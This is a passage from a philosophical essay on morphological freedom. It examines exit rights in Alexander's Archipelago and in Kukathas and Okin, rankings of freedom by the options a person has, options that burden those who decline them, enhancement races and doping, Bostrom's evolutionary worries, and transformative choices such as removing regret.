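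UniGov's most important task concerns children and the right to leave. Alexander imagines a lesbian atheist born to conservative Christians. She can get a free ticket to another island at any UniGov embassy, and if anyone uses the slightest coercion to stop her, UniGov will burn their city. A younger child may not know that she can leave, or may have learned to feel wicked for wanting to. UniGov therefore has strict laws on child-rearing, and every child must take a class in which a UniGov representative teaches them about the other communities and how to reach them. People with nowhere particular to go can move to the capital, which admits everyone.

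The capital matters because a right to leave is of little use to someone no island will take in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* treats the right to exclude, the right to exit and a group's right to run its own affairs as separate rights, so a person can have the right to leave one island while every other island may refuse them.

Nozick thought landowners could legitimately agree to boycott anyone who broke a common rule, and even anyone who dealt with the rule-breakers, but he did not expect such boycotts to hold, because some landowners would always be tempted to defect. Crooked Timber's *Thinking About Groups* (2017), a blog post, describes white residents who shun one family and any white person who refuses to join in. Each of them is only exercising freedom of association, yet the result resembles apartheid and can sustain itself. This seems more realistic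 than Nozick's prediction, because a shopkeeper who defects gains one family's business but loses everyone else's.

Alexander himself doubted that exit rights would achieve much. Americans can already choose among fifty states with different taxes, schools and gun laws, but few move for political reasons, because they have jobs, friends and family where they are. He treated the Archipelago as an idealized case for comparison and had more hope for subcultures and online groups, which people can join without moving.

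### Kukathas and the sea between the islands

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas had already used the image of an archipelago in his book *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). As Norton (2021) explains in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, the sea stands for a liberal society and the islands for associations, which need not be liberal. An association makes its own rules, and members who will not comply must leave. Kukathas cares more about conscience than about choice. He thinks freedom of association is valuable even to people with no interest in freedom, since it lets them live by their beliefs, whether or not they chose those beliefs.

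Alexander's islands have UniGov above them, but Kukathas rejects that kind of hierarchy. His publisher, Oxford University Press, describes his free society as "an archipelago of competing and overlapping jurisdictions", and the state is just one association among others. Kukathas sympathises with some forms of anarchism, though according to Mises Review's *The Inviolable Conscience* (2005) he allows the state some role. A compulsory class taught by a central official would be hard to fit into this arrangement.

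A lecture Kukathas gave before the book came out, *Can a Liberal Society Tolerate Illiberal Elements?* (2001), helps to explain his caution. In it, he imagined two societies that both forbid aggression. In the Federation of Liberty, the ban applies only between communities. Outsiders may shelter people who escape from a community, but they may not go in and free anyone by force, so even slavery could survive. In the Union of Liberty, the ban also applies inside every community, and nobody may lose a liberty without consent. Some court must then decide what counts as consent and who may intervene. Kukathas expected the most powerful groups to capture that court, which could then stop people from living by dissenting standards. He warned that either society might end up with little liberty.

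UniGov is a compromise between the two. It leaves most of each community's laws alone but uses overwhelming force to protect the right to leave. This avoids the slavery that the Federation would tolerate, but capture is still a danger. Whoever controls UniGov decides what counts as the slightest coercion, and a hostile official might decide that a mother's tears qualify.

### Who is able to leave?

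An exit right is the right to leave a community together with the practical ability to do so. Baccarini and Perhat, in *Living According to Conscience*, object that Kukathas's freedom of exit means only that nobody may coerce a person who wants to leave. They argue that people also need the capabilities to use this freedom.

In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997), the feminist political philosopher Susan Moller Okin gave reasons to think that women often lack such capabilities. She mainly opposed special rights for minority groups, as Kukathas does, but much of her argument also applies to leaving a group. She argued that defenders of group rights overlook differences within a group, where men usually have more power and speak for everyone. They also overlook the home, where children first form a sense of who they are. Some customs make it almost impossible for a woman to live independently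 of men, and if marriage is her only means of support, being allowed to leave does little to help her.

Okin quotes the elder of a small polygamous Jewish community in Yemen, who said that if his people moved to Israel, they would lose control of their daughters, wives and sisters. He evidently understood how much his authority depended on the women having nowhere else to go. Okin returned to the problem in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), whose subtitle refers to "realistic rights of exit".

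Okin asked whether multiculturalism is bad for women, and Kukathas reversed the question to ask whether feminism is bad for multiculturalism, as Reitman (2005) notes in *Multiculturalism and feminism*. His worry about the Union of Liberty suggests one reply to Okin, that an authority strong enough to change how families raise their daughters is strong enough to do great harm. Okin's own account of polygamy in France partly supports this. In the 1980s the French government quietly let immigrants bring in more than one wife, although women from the cultures concerned had warned against it. Wives later told reporters that polygamy had been barely tolerable in Africa and was unbearable in crowded French flats. The government then decided to recognise only one wife per husband, which left the other wives and their children vulnerable. Okin blames officials for ignoring the women for so long, but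 a defender of Kukathas could answer that officials often ignore women in this position.

People may also have good reasons to stay. *Exit, freedom and gender* (Kukathas, 2012) begins with an 1899 letter in which Kartini, a young Javanese woman, wrote that she could shake off the old traditions if love for her parents did not bind her more firmly. Free travel to another island would not have solved her problem, and no law could have made leaving painless without damaging something she valued. Okin could reply that Kartini's staying therefore did not show that she approved of the traditions.

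The political theorist Bhikhu Parekh reads Okin as wanting minorities to reform themselves before they receive any group rights. In *Varied Moral World* he calls this approach "impractical, dangerous, and counterproductive". He describes Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who freely wore headscarves, partly to reassure conservative parents and partly to show white boys how they wished to be treated. Many French feminists saw the headscarves only as a sign of subordination.

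These replies are stronger objections to reforming communities from outside than to helping individuals leave. A refuge, some money and a place that would admit her could have helped a wife in Paris without any official having to judge her culture. The same help would take nothing from a girl who wanted to stay, though her community might find it harder to keep other members.

### A community that removes the wish to leave

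Suppose an island offers each adult newcomer an implant that makes the thought of living anywhere else repellent. The newcomers all know what it does and agree to it, and nobody has ever left.

Nozick noticed a version of this problem in his model. Someone could imagine a world whose inhabitants were abject slaves but wanted above all to live there, so no other world could tempt them away. Nozick therefore ruled out imagining people in any way that the imaginer knows will make them want to stay. Ann's case shows why he needed the rule. Her neighbours must give her nearly 7 units while she might leave, but once an implant has removed her wish to leave, they can give her nothing and keep all 7.

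But Nozick's framework itself has no such rule. It may not exclude a community on paternalistic grounds, or even require people to wait and be informed before they join one. He thought a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery. The island would therefore be allowed. This damages his own case for the framework, because he expected people to filter out bad communities by leaving them, and nobody would leave this one however bad it became.

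Alexander's and Kukathas's proposals don't solve this problem either. UniGov's embassy would stay open, but nobody would visit it, and UniGov's class reaches only children. Kukathas protects beliefs that people did not choose, presumably including beliefs produced by an implant. A defender of the Federation of Liberty could say that victims of force may appoint an outsider to rescue them, but the island used no force, and people who no longer want to be rescued won't appoint anyone.

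Love, faith and habit also keep people where they are, and it would be absurd to forbid those. But these attachments weaken when a community treats its members badly. If the island halved everyone's food, a loving member might leave after a year and a devout one after ten, but the members with implants would never leave.

A framework could require newcomers to live on the island for a year without the implant and talk to an independent adviser. It could also require the implant to switch off for a month every few years so that members can reconsider. Nozick would probably call both rules paternalistic. The periodic break protects people better because it lets them react to what the island has become. The waiting period only checks that they knew what they were choosing, which leaves open whether that choice still binds someone whose values have changed.

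### Children who cannot live anywhere else

Suppose a community under the sea gives its children bodies that cannot survive in air. A girl there learns about the islands from UniGov's teacher and, at eighteen, wants to move to one, but using the free ticket would kill her.

Nozick said that children must somehow learn what alternatives the world offers, and recognised that this would trouble a community that did not want its young people to know about a place a hundred miles away with great sexual freedom. But the girl under the sea needs more than knowledge of the alternatives. In Kukathas's Federation, outsiders would have to leave her parents alone. His Union would presumably forbid parents to alter a child without her consent, and would have to forbid circumcision and footbinding for the same reason. Alexander's strict laws on child-rearing might cover her case, though he does not spell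 them out.

Parents who give their daughter a body that can live only under the sea cannot appeal to morphological freedom, since the body is hers. They might still point out that every upbringing rules out some ways of living. Parents on land give their children bodies that cannot live under the sea, and nobody objects. The best answer is that a child with ordinary lungs could live in any community on land, while this girl can live in only one community. If most people someday lived under water, the judgement might be reversed. So what a community owes its children depends partly on what other communities are like, and its members cannot work that out from their own ideals.

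Upbringing can have a similar effect without any change to the body. A religious community might teach its children only a private language and no trade that anyone else would pay for, so they could survive elsewhere only on charity. A workable rule might require that every child grow up able to live and support themselves in several communities that would admit them. It seems fair to charge the community for any extra teaching or medical treatment its children need in order to leave. If the community could not pay, the framework would have to, and the children would then have a positive right to that help from the framework.

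Whether the framework lasts may also depend on rules about children. Nozick accepted that all the adults living under it might contract out of it, because it would start again when the next generation came of age. That works only if nobody has engineered the children to want what their parents agreed to. If parents could pass on an aversion to leaving in their genes, no later generation would reconsider the contract. The result would be lock-in, meaning that one set of values or institutions becomes permanent.

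### Is the framework one more imposed future?

People under Nozick's framework may choose their community but not the rules between communities, so people other than imperialists also live under rules they never agreed to. Only a world without common rules would avoid this, but in that world the strongest community could impose its own rules on the others.

Each arrangement also burdens some groups more than others. Nozick thought that missionaries who hope to convert everyone, but only by persuasion, could support his framework. They would have much stronger reason to object to Alexander's Archipelago, where they could not broadcast to any island that refused to listen. A community that wants to keep its children from learning about other ways of life would lose little under Kukathas's arrangement but a great deal under UniGov, whose teacher reaches every child.

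In this sense, a framework is one particular future, and its defenders should say so, but it leaves people more to decide than a designed utopia does. Kukathas usefully distinguishes rules about how communities treat one another from rules about "what laws every community must have". Monks and capitalists can both obey a ban on invasion while living quite differently, and neither group has to believe that variety is good. They could not both live as they wished under a law that made everyone pray or accept a memory implant. Nozick wrote that questions about the character of communities "should not be settled by anyone for anyone else". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* reports that in 2001 he still held that a society should coercively demand only an "ethics of respect", made up of negative rights.

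Rules against war, pollution and forced modification fit that description fairly well, but rules about children do not. A compulsory class and a duty to raise children who can leave both regulate family life. They also express the view, which some communities reject, that people should be able to leave the way of life they grew up in. The best reason for imposing that view is that children never chose to join their community. Adults on an island can say they accepted its rules, but the girl under the sea cannot. In that respect she is like an outsider whom the community has altered without permission, and the framework is mainly meant to protect outsiders.

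Nozick expected the details to change. Different regions could try slightly different frameworks and learn from one another, as long as all remained voluntary. He said much less about the authority that would enforce the rules. It must be strong enough to stop any community from conquering another, which might make it strong enough to conquer them all. He left the problem of controlling it to the existing literature on federations and the separation of powers. In Alexander's story, a wizard who does not want to rule sets up the authority, a role that some people might now give to an AI. Kukathas's overlapping jurisdictions would leave a would-be tyrant less power to seize, but they might also leave nobody strong enough to free people enslaved on one of the islands.

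## Does every new option make people freer?

Scott Alexander was free to ignore the doughnuts in the doctors' lounge, but he would have preferred not to have the choice. Defenders of morphological freedom usually treat a new way of changing the body as a gain for people who want it and no loss for anyone else, since nobody has to use it. That reasoning assumes that each new option makes people freer and that turning it down is no burden.

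### Counting options

Suppose Jill, a new graduate, wants to be a civil engineer, and engineering is the only profession open to her. She gets the job she would have picked from a full range of careers, so a traditional economist, who looks only at what she gets, would see no difference. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, uses her case to introduce the view that options can matter even when nobody takes them. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, had already separated the intrinsic value of freedom from its usefulness for getting other things. If choice has intrinsic value, Jill has lost something, and it makes sense to ask how much.

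In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) approached the question with three axioms. For finite sets of options A and B, A ≽ B means that A offers at least as much freedom as B, A ≻ B means that it offers more, and A ~ B means that they offer the same amount.

- Indifference: people with only one option are equally free, whatever that option is. For all x and y, {x} ~ {y}.
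- Monotonicity: two options give more freedom than one of them alone. If x and y are different, {x, y} ≻ {x}.
- Independence: adding the same new option to two sets, or taking it away again, does not change how they compare. If x is in neither A nor B, then A ≽ B exactly when A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}.

Each axiom looks harmless. But if the comparisons are also transitive, so that a set at least as free as B is at least as free as anything B matches or beats, only one ranking satisfies all three. Writing #A for the number of options in A, the ranking is

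A ≽ B if and only if #A ≥ #B.

So one person is freer than another exactly when she has more options.

These axioms give the wrong result for three cars that differ only in colour. By Indifference, {blue car} ~ {train}, so by Independence, adding a red car to both sides gives {red car, blue car} ~ {red car, train}. By Monotonicity, {blue car, green car} ≻ {blue car}, and adding the red car again gives {red car, blue car, green car} ≻ {red car, blue car}. It follows that {red car, blue car, green car} ≻ {red car, train}, so someone choosing among three colours of the same car counts as freer than someone choosing between a car and a train.

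Ranking clinics by the number of options they offer would put one with forty shades of green skin above one with antibiotics, a magnetic sense and a change of sex. Pattanaik and Xu did not recommend this ranking, and called counting a "naive principle". Their result is most useful as a warning that one of the axioms must be rejected.

Foster tested how much each axiom contributes by weakening it. If adding a second option can leave freedom unchanged but can't reduce it, two rankings satisfy the axioms: counting, and a trivial ranking on which everyone is equally free. If Independence is also limited to adding a shared option, not removing one, the rankings that satisfy the axioms count options up to some limit and ignore the rest. With a limit of ten, a person with ten possible implants is as free as a person with ten thousand. All these rankings still treat options as interchangeable, which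 Foster attributes mainly to Indifference.

### Variety and quality

Amartya Sen also objected to Indifference, because he thought it absurd to measure people's freedom without asking what they value. The counting rule implies that someone choosing among three options she considers bad, awful and gruesome is as free as someone choosing among three she considers good, excellent and superb. Sen's objection seems right, but it can be taken too far. If an economist ranks sets of options only by their best member, Jill is again as free with engineering alone as with fifty careers that include it.

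Foster describes a compromise for people who do not yet know what they will want, which is to compare sets of options under each preference they might come to have. Suppose Jill may come to prefer either driving or trains, and does not care about colour. If she prefers driving, the three cars are as good as the car and the train, and if she prefers trains, the car and the train are better. The smaller set therefore offers more freedom. But many pairs of sets cannot be ranked this way. A car and a train suit a future driver better than a bicycle and a train do, but suit a future cyclist worse.

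Pattanaik and Xu blamed Independence rather than Indifference, because Independence doesn't account for how similar the options are. In later work they sorted options into the smallest possible number of groups, each containing only options that resemble one another, and counted the groups. Three cars then count as one option, and a car and a train count as two. This fixes the example, but someone has to judge which options resemble each other. Most people see green skin and blue skin as variations on a single odd idea, but the difference might be what matters most to Erik Sprague, who altered the surface of his body to see how others would respond to him.

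Peragine and Romero-Medina (2001), in *On Preference, Freedom and Diversity*, combine similarity with preferences. One of their measures keeps only the options a person might choose under at least one of the preferences she could have, then counts the groups of similar ones. Suppose Jill might choose the car or the train, which gives a count of two. Someone then offers her a flying machine that she would prefer to both under any of those preferences. It becomes the only option she might choose, so the count falls to one. By this measure, oddly, gaining a better option has made her less free.

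Most people would regard that as a defect, since Jill can still take the train. But if everyone else prefers the flying machine too, the railway may close. A measure of one person's options at one moment misses this, because it takes those options as given and leaves out how other people respond.

Another problem with preferences is that people adjust them to what they can have. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, gives the example of Bob, who would rather be a doctor than a farmer. A new government closes the medical schools, and Bob comes to prefer farming. If we measure his freedom only by whether he can have the job he most wants, he is as free as he was before. Costella thinks preferences can still serve as evidence of whether an option helps Bob express himself. He expresses something by becoming a farmer only if he could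 have rejected farming for a meaningfully different alternative.

That idea suits morphological freedom. A person's decision to have or refuse an implant shows something about her only if she could have chosen otherwise. But the idea also makes the value of an option depend on what choosing or refusing it means to people, and a new option can change that meaning for the worse. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* gives a more radical reason to look beyond the number of options. It sets out five conditions that seem plausible if choice is valuable for its own sake, and argues that they cannot all hold. If choice has no value of its own, the value of an additional option depends only on its effects on people, which may be harmful overall.

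### Options that harm those who decline them

In "Is More Choice Better than Less?" (1982), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin rejected the ordinary view that an additional option makes people who want it better off and leaves nobody worse off. According to Pomona College's *Dworkin on Choice*, a note for a philosophy course, that view rests on the fact that nobody has to take the option. But deciding takes time and effort, and someone who could have acted differently can be held to account for the result.

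Dworkin also considered a cashier who works nights in a convenience store and does not want to be able to open the safe. He trusts himself to use the combination sensibly, which would mean opening the safe if someone held a gun to his head. But robbers know this too, so having the combination makes him worth robbing. He would be better off without the combination, even though using it is his best choice once robbers arrive.

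The economist Thomas Schelling had found the same pattern in bargaining. A union leader whose members refuse to let him accept a pay cut is in a strong position, because management gains nothing by holding out for one. If the members let him accept one, management may insist on it. He must then accept the cut or call a strike, and either choice may leave the members worse off than if he had never had permission.

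A similar thing could happen to a nurse whose manager wants her to work for thirty hours without sleep. At present she can reply that no one can do it safely. If a drug made it safe, she would have to say that she didn't want to, and the manager could ask what would change her mind. She would have less bargaining power even if she never took the drug.

David Velleman applies these ideas in *Against the Right to Die*. He believes that some people are entitled to help in dying, but he opposes a general right to it. To set aside worries about mistakes, he assumes that patients never choose death when they would be better off alive. He argues that the right would still harm some of them by taking away the possibility of staying alive by default.

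His example is a dinner invitation. Until a man's neighbour invites him to dinner, he can be absent by default. Once invited, he has to accept or decline. He might prefer accepting to declining, but prefer most of all never to have been invited. Asking him beforehand whether he would like an invitation would put him in the same position.

In the same way, others would see a patient who could have death on request as alive by choice, and they could ask him for his reasons. Velleman thinks that many sick people depend on conversation and respect for most of what makes their lives worth living, and that they could lose both if others found their reasons for living inadequate. Even if the relatives, who bear much of the cost of care, say nothing, the patient will guess what they are thinking. He may then rationally choose to die, although he would have been best off if he had never been given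 the option.

The same applies to the deaf man whom Sandberg's health official hopes to cure. While nobody could restore his hearing, his deafness was no more a choice than his height. Once an operation exists, he is deaf because he declined it, and every employer who hires an interpreter for him can wonder why he did. In the economists' notation, his options have changed from {deaf} to {deaf by choice, hearing}, and he can no longer be deaf without having to explain it. A defender of the counting rule could therefore reply that this case doesn't test the rule, because the operation removed an option as well as adding some. That is true, but hardly any new technology adds an option without also changing the existing ones.

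In Oregon, where assisted dying has been legal since 1997, doctors reported that about 46% of patients who used the law in 2022 were worried about being a burden on family, friends or carers, and 86% about losing their autonomy. The figures fit Velleman's suspicion that people think about the burden they place on others, but they do not show that these patients would have been happier without the option, because they may well have minded being a burden before they had it.

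Velleman anticipates the charge of paternalism. He assumes that people will use their options perfectly and thinks the person making the offer does the harm, whereas a paternalist withholds options because people may use them badly. He compares the right to die to a right to duel in a society obsessed with honour. If duelling is illegal, a gentleman can decline to fight without losing face, so a ban removes his main reason for fighting.

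Velleman's remedy is harder to apply to bodily changes than his diagnosis. A ban on duels does duellists little harm, since most of them fight only to avoid disgrace. A ban on the operation would spare deaf people from having to justify staying deaf, but it would also force those who want to hear to remain deaf. Velleman's argument also depends on other people demanding an excuse. He says our culture is extremely hostile to a life of passivity and dependence. In a culture where nobody demanded an excuse, the new option would do far less harm.

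These cases also do not show that people generally have too many options. In 2010, Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 experiments on "choice overload", with about 5,000 participants, and found that giving people more options had an average effect of almost zero, although some experiments found harm and others benefit. Most of these experiments concerned shopping, so we can learn little from them about someone declining a cure. In *Do we have too much choice?*, Schmidt (2025) rejects the view that more choice stops being important near the level that well-off people in rich countries now have. Schmidt's view of choice in general is compatible with Velleman's view of particular offers.

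### A race that both workers lose

Velleman's patient suffers because of what others think. Competition can do similar damage even if nobody has any opinion about the person who refuses.

Two equally able workers compete for a bonus worth 10, which they split if they remain equal. An enhancement that costs 3, counting money and side effects, would let either of them win the whole bonus against an unenhanced rival. If neither is enhanced, each gets 5. If only one is enhanced, that worker gets 7 and the other gets 0. If both are enhanced, they are equal again, and each gets 5 minus the cost of 3, or 2.

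Each worker does better by enhancing, whatever the other does. Enhancing yields 7 instead of 5 against an unenhanced rival, and 2 instead of 0 against an enhanced one. So both enhance and get 2 each, although they would have got 5 each if neither had enhanced. They could promise each other not to enhance, but each would gain 2 by breaking the promise.

The advantage the workers are buying is a positional good, something whose value to its owner depends on having more of it than others. The economist Fred Hirsch, who introduced the term in the 1970s, compared such competition to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. But most enhancements would not be purely positional. A better memory might help a worker win a bonus and also make it easier to learn Italian. Let b be the benefit a worker gets from the enhancement regardless of what the rival does.

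| | Rival not enhanced | Rival enhanced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worker not enhanced | 5 | 0 |
| Worker enhanced | 7 + b | 2 + b |

When both enhance, each gets 2 + b, which is less than 5 only when the benefit b is below 3. The race leaves them worse off if b is 1, since each ends up with 3, but if b is 4 they each gain by getting 6, because the enhancement's benefit outweighs its drawbacks even without any bonus.

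The private benefit can even be negative. Suppose the drug makes people irritable, so that b is −1. Each worker still gets 1 more by enhancing than by refusing, whatever the rival does, so both enhance and end up with only 1. More generally, for a bonus V and a cost c, enhancing changes a worker's payoff by V/2 − c + b. Workers therefore enhance and end up worse off whenever b lies between c − V/2 and c, which here means between −2 and 3. If the bonus were 20, the range would be −7 to 3, so higher stakes can lead people to accept much worse changes.

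People also differ in how much they benefit from a change. If b is 4 for one worker and 0 for the other, the race leaves them with 6 and 2, so the first is 1 better off than before and the second is 3 worse off. A ban would spare the second worker that loss but deny the first the gain. Both could appeal to morphological freedom, the first for the right to change and the second for a right to refuse that is worth having.

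### Doping as a test

Elite athletics resembles the two workers' situation, because a medal goes to whoever is faster than the rest. Doping is hard to study, because athletes who dope have strong reasons to deny it. In a study published in 2018, Rolf Ulrich and colleagues found a way around this when they surveyed 2,167 athletes at two events in 2011, the world athletics championships in Daegu and the Pan-Arab Games in Doha.

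Each athlete thought of somebody's birthday and kept it secret. Depending on the date, about a third of them answered a harmless question about it, to which half would truthfully say yes. The others had to say whether they had knowingly doped in the past year. Nobody could tell which question a particular athlete had answered, but the researchers could work out the overall share who had doped. If 46% said yes, about 16 points would come from the harmless question. The other 30 would come from the two-thirds who were asked about doping, which implies that close to 45% of them had doped.

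The estimate was 43.6% for Daegu (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 47.9%) and 57.1% for Doha (52.4% to 61.8%). Drug tests at the same events came back positive for far fewer athletes, about 0.5% of those tested in Daegu and 3.6% in Doha. The estimates and test results do not measure quite the same thing, because tests miss drugs that have already left the body.

A 2013 study by James Connor and colleagues gives more insight into why athletes dope than a survey of how many do. They asked 212 athletes at a track and field meeting in North America whether they would hypothetically take an illegal but undetectable drug that guaranteed an Olympic gold medal but killed them five years later. Two said they would. Thirteen said they would if the drug were deadly but legal, and 25 said they would if it were illegal but harmless.

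People were therefore more willing to enhance when it had fewer drawbacks, as the model predicts. But 187 athletes turned down a certain gold medal that would not have hurt them, so winning without breaking the rules evidently mattered to them, and the model leaves that out. Some may also have lied, since Connor's survey did not disguise individual answers as Ulrich's did. Many of the athletes were also young and competed some way below world championship level. The two studies together suggest that rivalry pushes many competitors into enhancement, but not that it pushes all of them. Connor's results also give a reason to expect more pressure where an enhancement is legal, as most enhancements would be outside sport.

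A ban can be hard to enforce even when everyone would benefit from it. In the workers' race, a worker gains 2 by cheating, so the expected penalty must be more than 2. If inspectors catch one cheat in ten, the fine has to exceed 20, twice the value of the bonus. Inspectors could catch more by testing people's blood or scanning their brains, but that would intrude on the bodies that morphological freedom is supposed to protect.

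### Enhancements that help the people who go without

The philosopher Allen Buchanan thinks critics of enhancement focus too much on competition. In *Beyond Humanity?* (2011), he argues that many enhancements would make people more productive and that much of the benefit would go to others, as it did with literacy and computers. A scientist with a better memory may win a job over a rival, but she may also find a treatment that the rival needs. Some abilities become more useful as more people acquire them, because people can then work together in new ways.

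The model can include spillovers by supposing that each worker gains an amount s whenever the other is enhanced. This doesn't change anyone's incentives, since neither worker controls the other's decision. But when both enhance, each now gets 2 + b + s, so they do worse than before only if b + s is less than 3. With a private benefit of 1 and a spillover of 3, each gets 6, and both are better off than before.

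Buchanan's point is a strong reply to anyone who expects enhancement to leave everybody worse off, but it is weaker in the case of a worker who refuses enhancement. With a spillover of 3, she gets 3 instead of her previous 5. The others' enhancement compensates her only if the spillover is at least 5. That might happen with cures for diseases, but it is less likely if the enhanced workers mostly use their abilities to win bonuses.

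### Bostrom and the long run

A refuser who loses one bonus can try for another. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom asks what happens if such contests go on for a very long time and the winners multiply. Evolution has produced creatures who enjoy music, jokes, friendship and games, but Bostrom thinks we can't safely assume that it will keep producing things people value, because selection favours whatever spreads. In his view, people's pleasures have survived only because they were useful to their ancestors or at least did not hold them back much.

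In one of his scenarios, minds run on computers, where they can copy themselves in moments and exchange parts. A mind might do better in the market by replacing its own way of reasoning about a task with a standard module bought from a specialist. After enough replacements, there might be plenty of intelligent activity but no conscious person left to enjoy it. In another scenario, some beings could still enjoy life, but they compete with others who spend nothing on leisure. Much human play and display may have evolved to advertise hidden qualities, such as intelligence and good health. If employers and partners could inspect these qualities directly, the advertising would be a waste, and beings who dropped it would have more resources to copy themselves.

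A small advantage in growth is enough to turn a rare way of life into the most common one. Suppose that 99% of a population like to spend time on art and friendship and grow by 1% a year, while the remaining 1% care only for work and grow by 2%. After about 470 years the two groups are the same size, and after another 470 the workers make up 99%. This can happen without anyone being forced to give up art and without any individual changing.

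Yet in this example the number of art lovers has also grown. Selection shrinks their share but eliminates them only if the workers can also take the resources they live on, for example by outbidding them for land and energy. Secure property might therefore let a slow-growing way of life survive for a long time in a world shaped mostly by others. Bostrom's argument is more worrying where property is insecure or where the art lovers must sell their labour to live.

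Bostrom concludes that in some circumstances the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changes which ways of life succeed, for instance by taxing or subsidising them. Many independent communities could not do this, because any that subsidised its poets would grow more slowly than a neighbour that did not. This is a serious difficulty for Nozick, whose filter removes the communities that people leave. Even with that filter operating in Bostrom's world, a community that everyone loves can disappear because its neighbours reproduce faster.

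### Will some people always hold out?

Sandberg is more optimistic about variety because he expects that some people will always hold back from what the majority adopts. Even if most people chose the same popular changes, as they chose to have telephones, he thinks a noticeable fraction would refuse because refusing would define them more sharply. He grants that peer pressure and prejudice are still strong.

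Suppose a worker enjoys being the one who stayed as she was, and values this at d. If her rival is enhanced, she gets d by refusing and 2 + b by enhancing, where b is the private benefit of enhancement. If b is 1, she will refuse whenever d is above 3. The pleasure of being different shrinks as more people share it, so we would expect only a minority to hold out, which is roughly what Sandberg predicts.

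This makes it plausible that some variety will survive. But a worker for whom d is 4 got 5 before the enhancement existed, so she is worse off now even though she gladly refuses it. Sandberg's reply also applies better to differences that people can enjoy showing to others than to the deaf man, who never wanted to be unusual. A taste for being different also has to survive the same competition as every other taste over the centuries Bostrom considers.

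### Pressure and coercion

*An Institutional Right to Die Neither Coercive Nor Immoral* reads Velleman as arguing that a right to die would coerce terminally ill people. If that were his claim, it would be easy to reject, because coercion requires someone to threaten to make a person worse off than he is entitled to be unless he complies. The relatives Velleman describes threaten nothing and may not even want the patient to die. They do put him under pressure, which nobody has to intend, because refusing has a drawback for him that gives him a reason to give in.

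The workers in the race are under pressure too. When one of them enhances, the other loses 5, but she was entitled only to a fair chance at the bonus, not to half of it. Their employer would be coercing her if it told her to get the implant or lose a job that her contract guaranteed. If it instead promoted whoever sold the most, and only enhanced workers could sell enough, she would be under pressure but not coerced, though the two might feel much the same to her.

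Some arrangements are hard to classify. The US Air Force has given dextroamphetamine to pilots on long missions to keep them awake. Its consent form described taking the drug as voluntary but warned that a commander could find a pilot who declined it unfit for the mission. The same wording could describe a reasonable precaution, if tired pilots are dangerous, or a threat, if commanders grounded rested pilots to make an example of them.

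The distinction affects who has done wrong. A surgeon who operates on someone acting under a threat lacks valid consent, but one who enhances a worker seeking a bonus ordinarily has it, provided that the worker understands the risks and has a tolerable alternative. If every pressure cancelled consent, nobody could consent to take a job. The worker's complaint is therefore against the rules of the competition, not against the surgeon or even her rival. A purely negative right to morphological freedom gives her no grounds for that complaint, since no one has interfered with her.

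One way a government could protect her is to stop employers from demanding enhancements or asking about them. A 2008 American law does something similar for genetic information, forbidding most employers to use it in decisions about hiring and promotion and restricting when they can ask for it. Such a rule would help against prejudice, but not much against a rival who really does sell more, because an employer can reward sales without knowing how anyone achieved them.

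Alternatively, the government could limit the race itself. Mill considered a similar case in *Principles of Political Economy*. Suppose factory workers could earn nearly as much in nine hours as in ten if they all worked nine. Each would still gain by working the tenth hour while the others went home, so they might need a law to get the shorter day they all wanted. Mill saw that such a law would carry out the workers' wishes rather than override them. The argument works only if the workers mostly want the same thing, and it is weaker for enhancements that many people want for their own sake.

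The government could also narrow the gap between winning and losing. Suppose the winner of the bonus gets 7.5 and the loser 2.5. A worker who enhances alone then gets 4.5, which is less than the 5 she had. If her rival enhances and she refuses, she gets 2.5, which is more than the 2 she would get by joining in. So a worker will enhance only if it brings her a private benefit worth more than 0.5, and nobody has to inspect anyone's body. But employers offer bonuses to encourage hard work, and a smaller gap gives people less reason to work hard.

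## What if the change alters the person who chose it?

The two workers competing for a bonus ended up poorer, but they kept their original values, so they could complain that the race had not been worth it. If a change alters someone's values, they may be unable to make that complaint.

Suppose Vera, a nurse, misread a chart eleven years ago and gave a patient a fatal dose. An inquiry blamed the hospital's labelling, but she still goes over that night most days. A clinic offers to remove her capacity for regret, the painful wish that she had chosen differently. She would still remember the patient and know she had made a mistake. She understands the operation and nobody is pressing her to have it.

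Vera consents to an operation that will leave her unable to feel regret. If the clinic asks her a year later whether she regrets it, she will say no, even if it has wrecked her marriage.

Sandberg's 2001 argument does not cover Vera's case, because it leaves out changes to motivation, along with children and mental illness. Sandberg says such cases do not count against the general right, since any ethical system has "messy borderlands". That is a fair answer about children, who raise difficulties for every theory of rights, but it is less convincing about changes to values. He also argues that people want to transform themselves partly as an open-ended process in which their ideals and values change too. If so, Vera's case is an extreme form of something he thinks the right is for, rather than a borderline case.

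### Choosing without knowing what it will be like

The philosopher L. A. Paul has done the most to explain why such choices are difficult. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, Paul (2019) imagines that Dracula offers you one chance to become a vampire. Your friends who accepted are delighted with their new lives, but they say you would have to become a vampire to understand. You also wonder whether the bite changed what they want.

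Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it is of a new kind and a person can learn what it is like only by having it, as with seeing colour for the first time. An experience is personally transformative if it changes something central about what a person cares about or how they see themselves. A transformative experience is both epistemically and personally transformative. Becoming a vampire would qualify, and Paul thinks having a child, emigrating or joining the army often does too.

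The usual theory of rational choice tells people to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. In an interview with The Good Men Project, Paul says this works well for choosing an ice cream, because the customer already knows how much she likes chocolate and pistachio. Vera has no such knowledge. Suppose she values her present life at 50 on a scale of 0 to 100. The operation has a 90% chance of working and a 10% chance of leaving her with a life worth 20. If v is the value of a life without regret, the expected value of the operation is

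0.9v + 0.1 × 20 = 0.9v + 2.

This is more than 50 only if v is above about 53. Vera could get a better estimate of the 90% from a larger clinical trial, but v depends on what living without regret would be like for her, and she can't find that out until she has done it.

She may not need to know v exactly. If regret had made her life so miserable that she valued it at 5, any v above about 3.3 would justify the operation, and she could be fairly confident that v was higher than that. Paul's argument is therefore weaker for people who are desperate than for people who are doing reasonably well, who include most of those who might want an enhancement.

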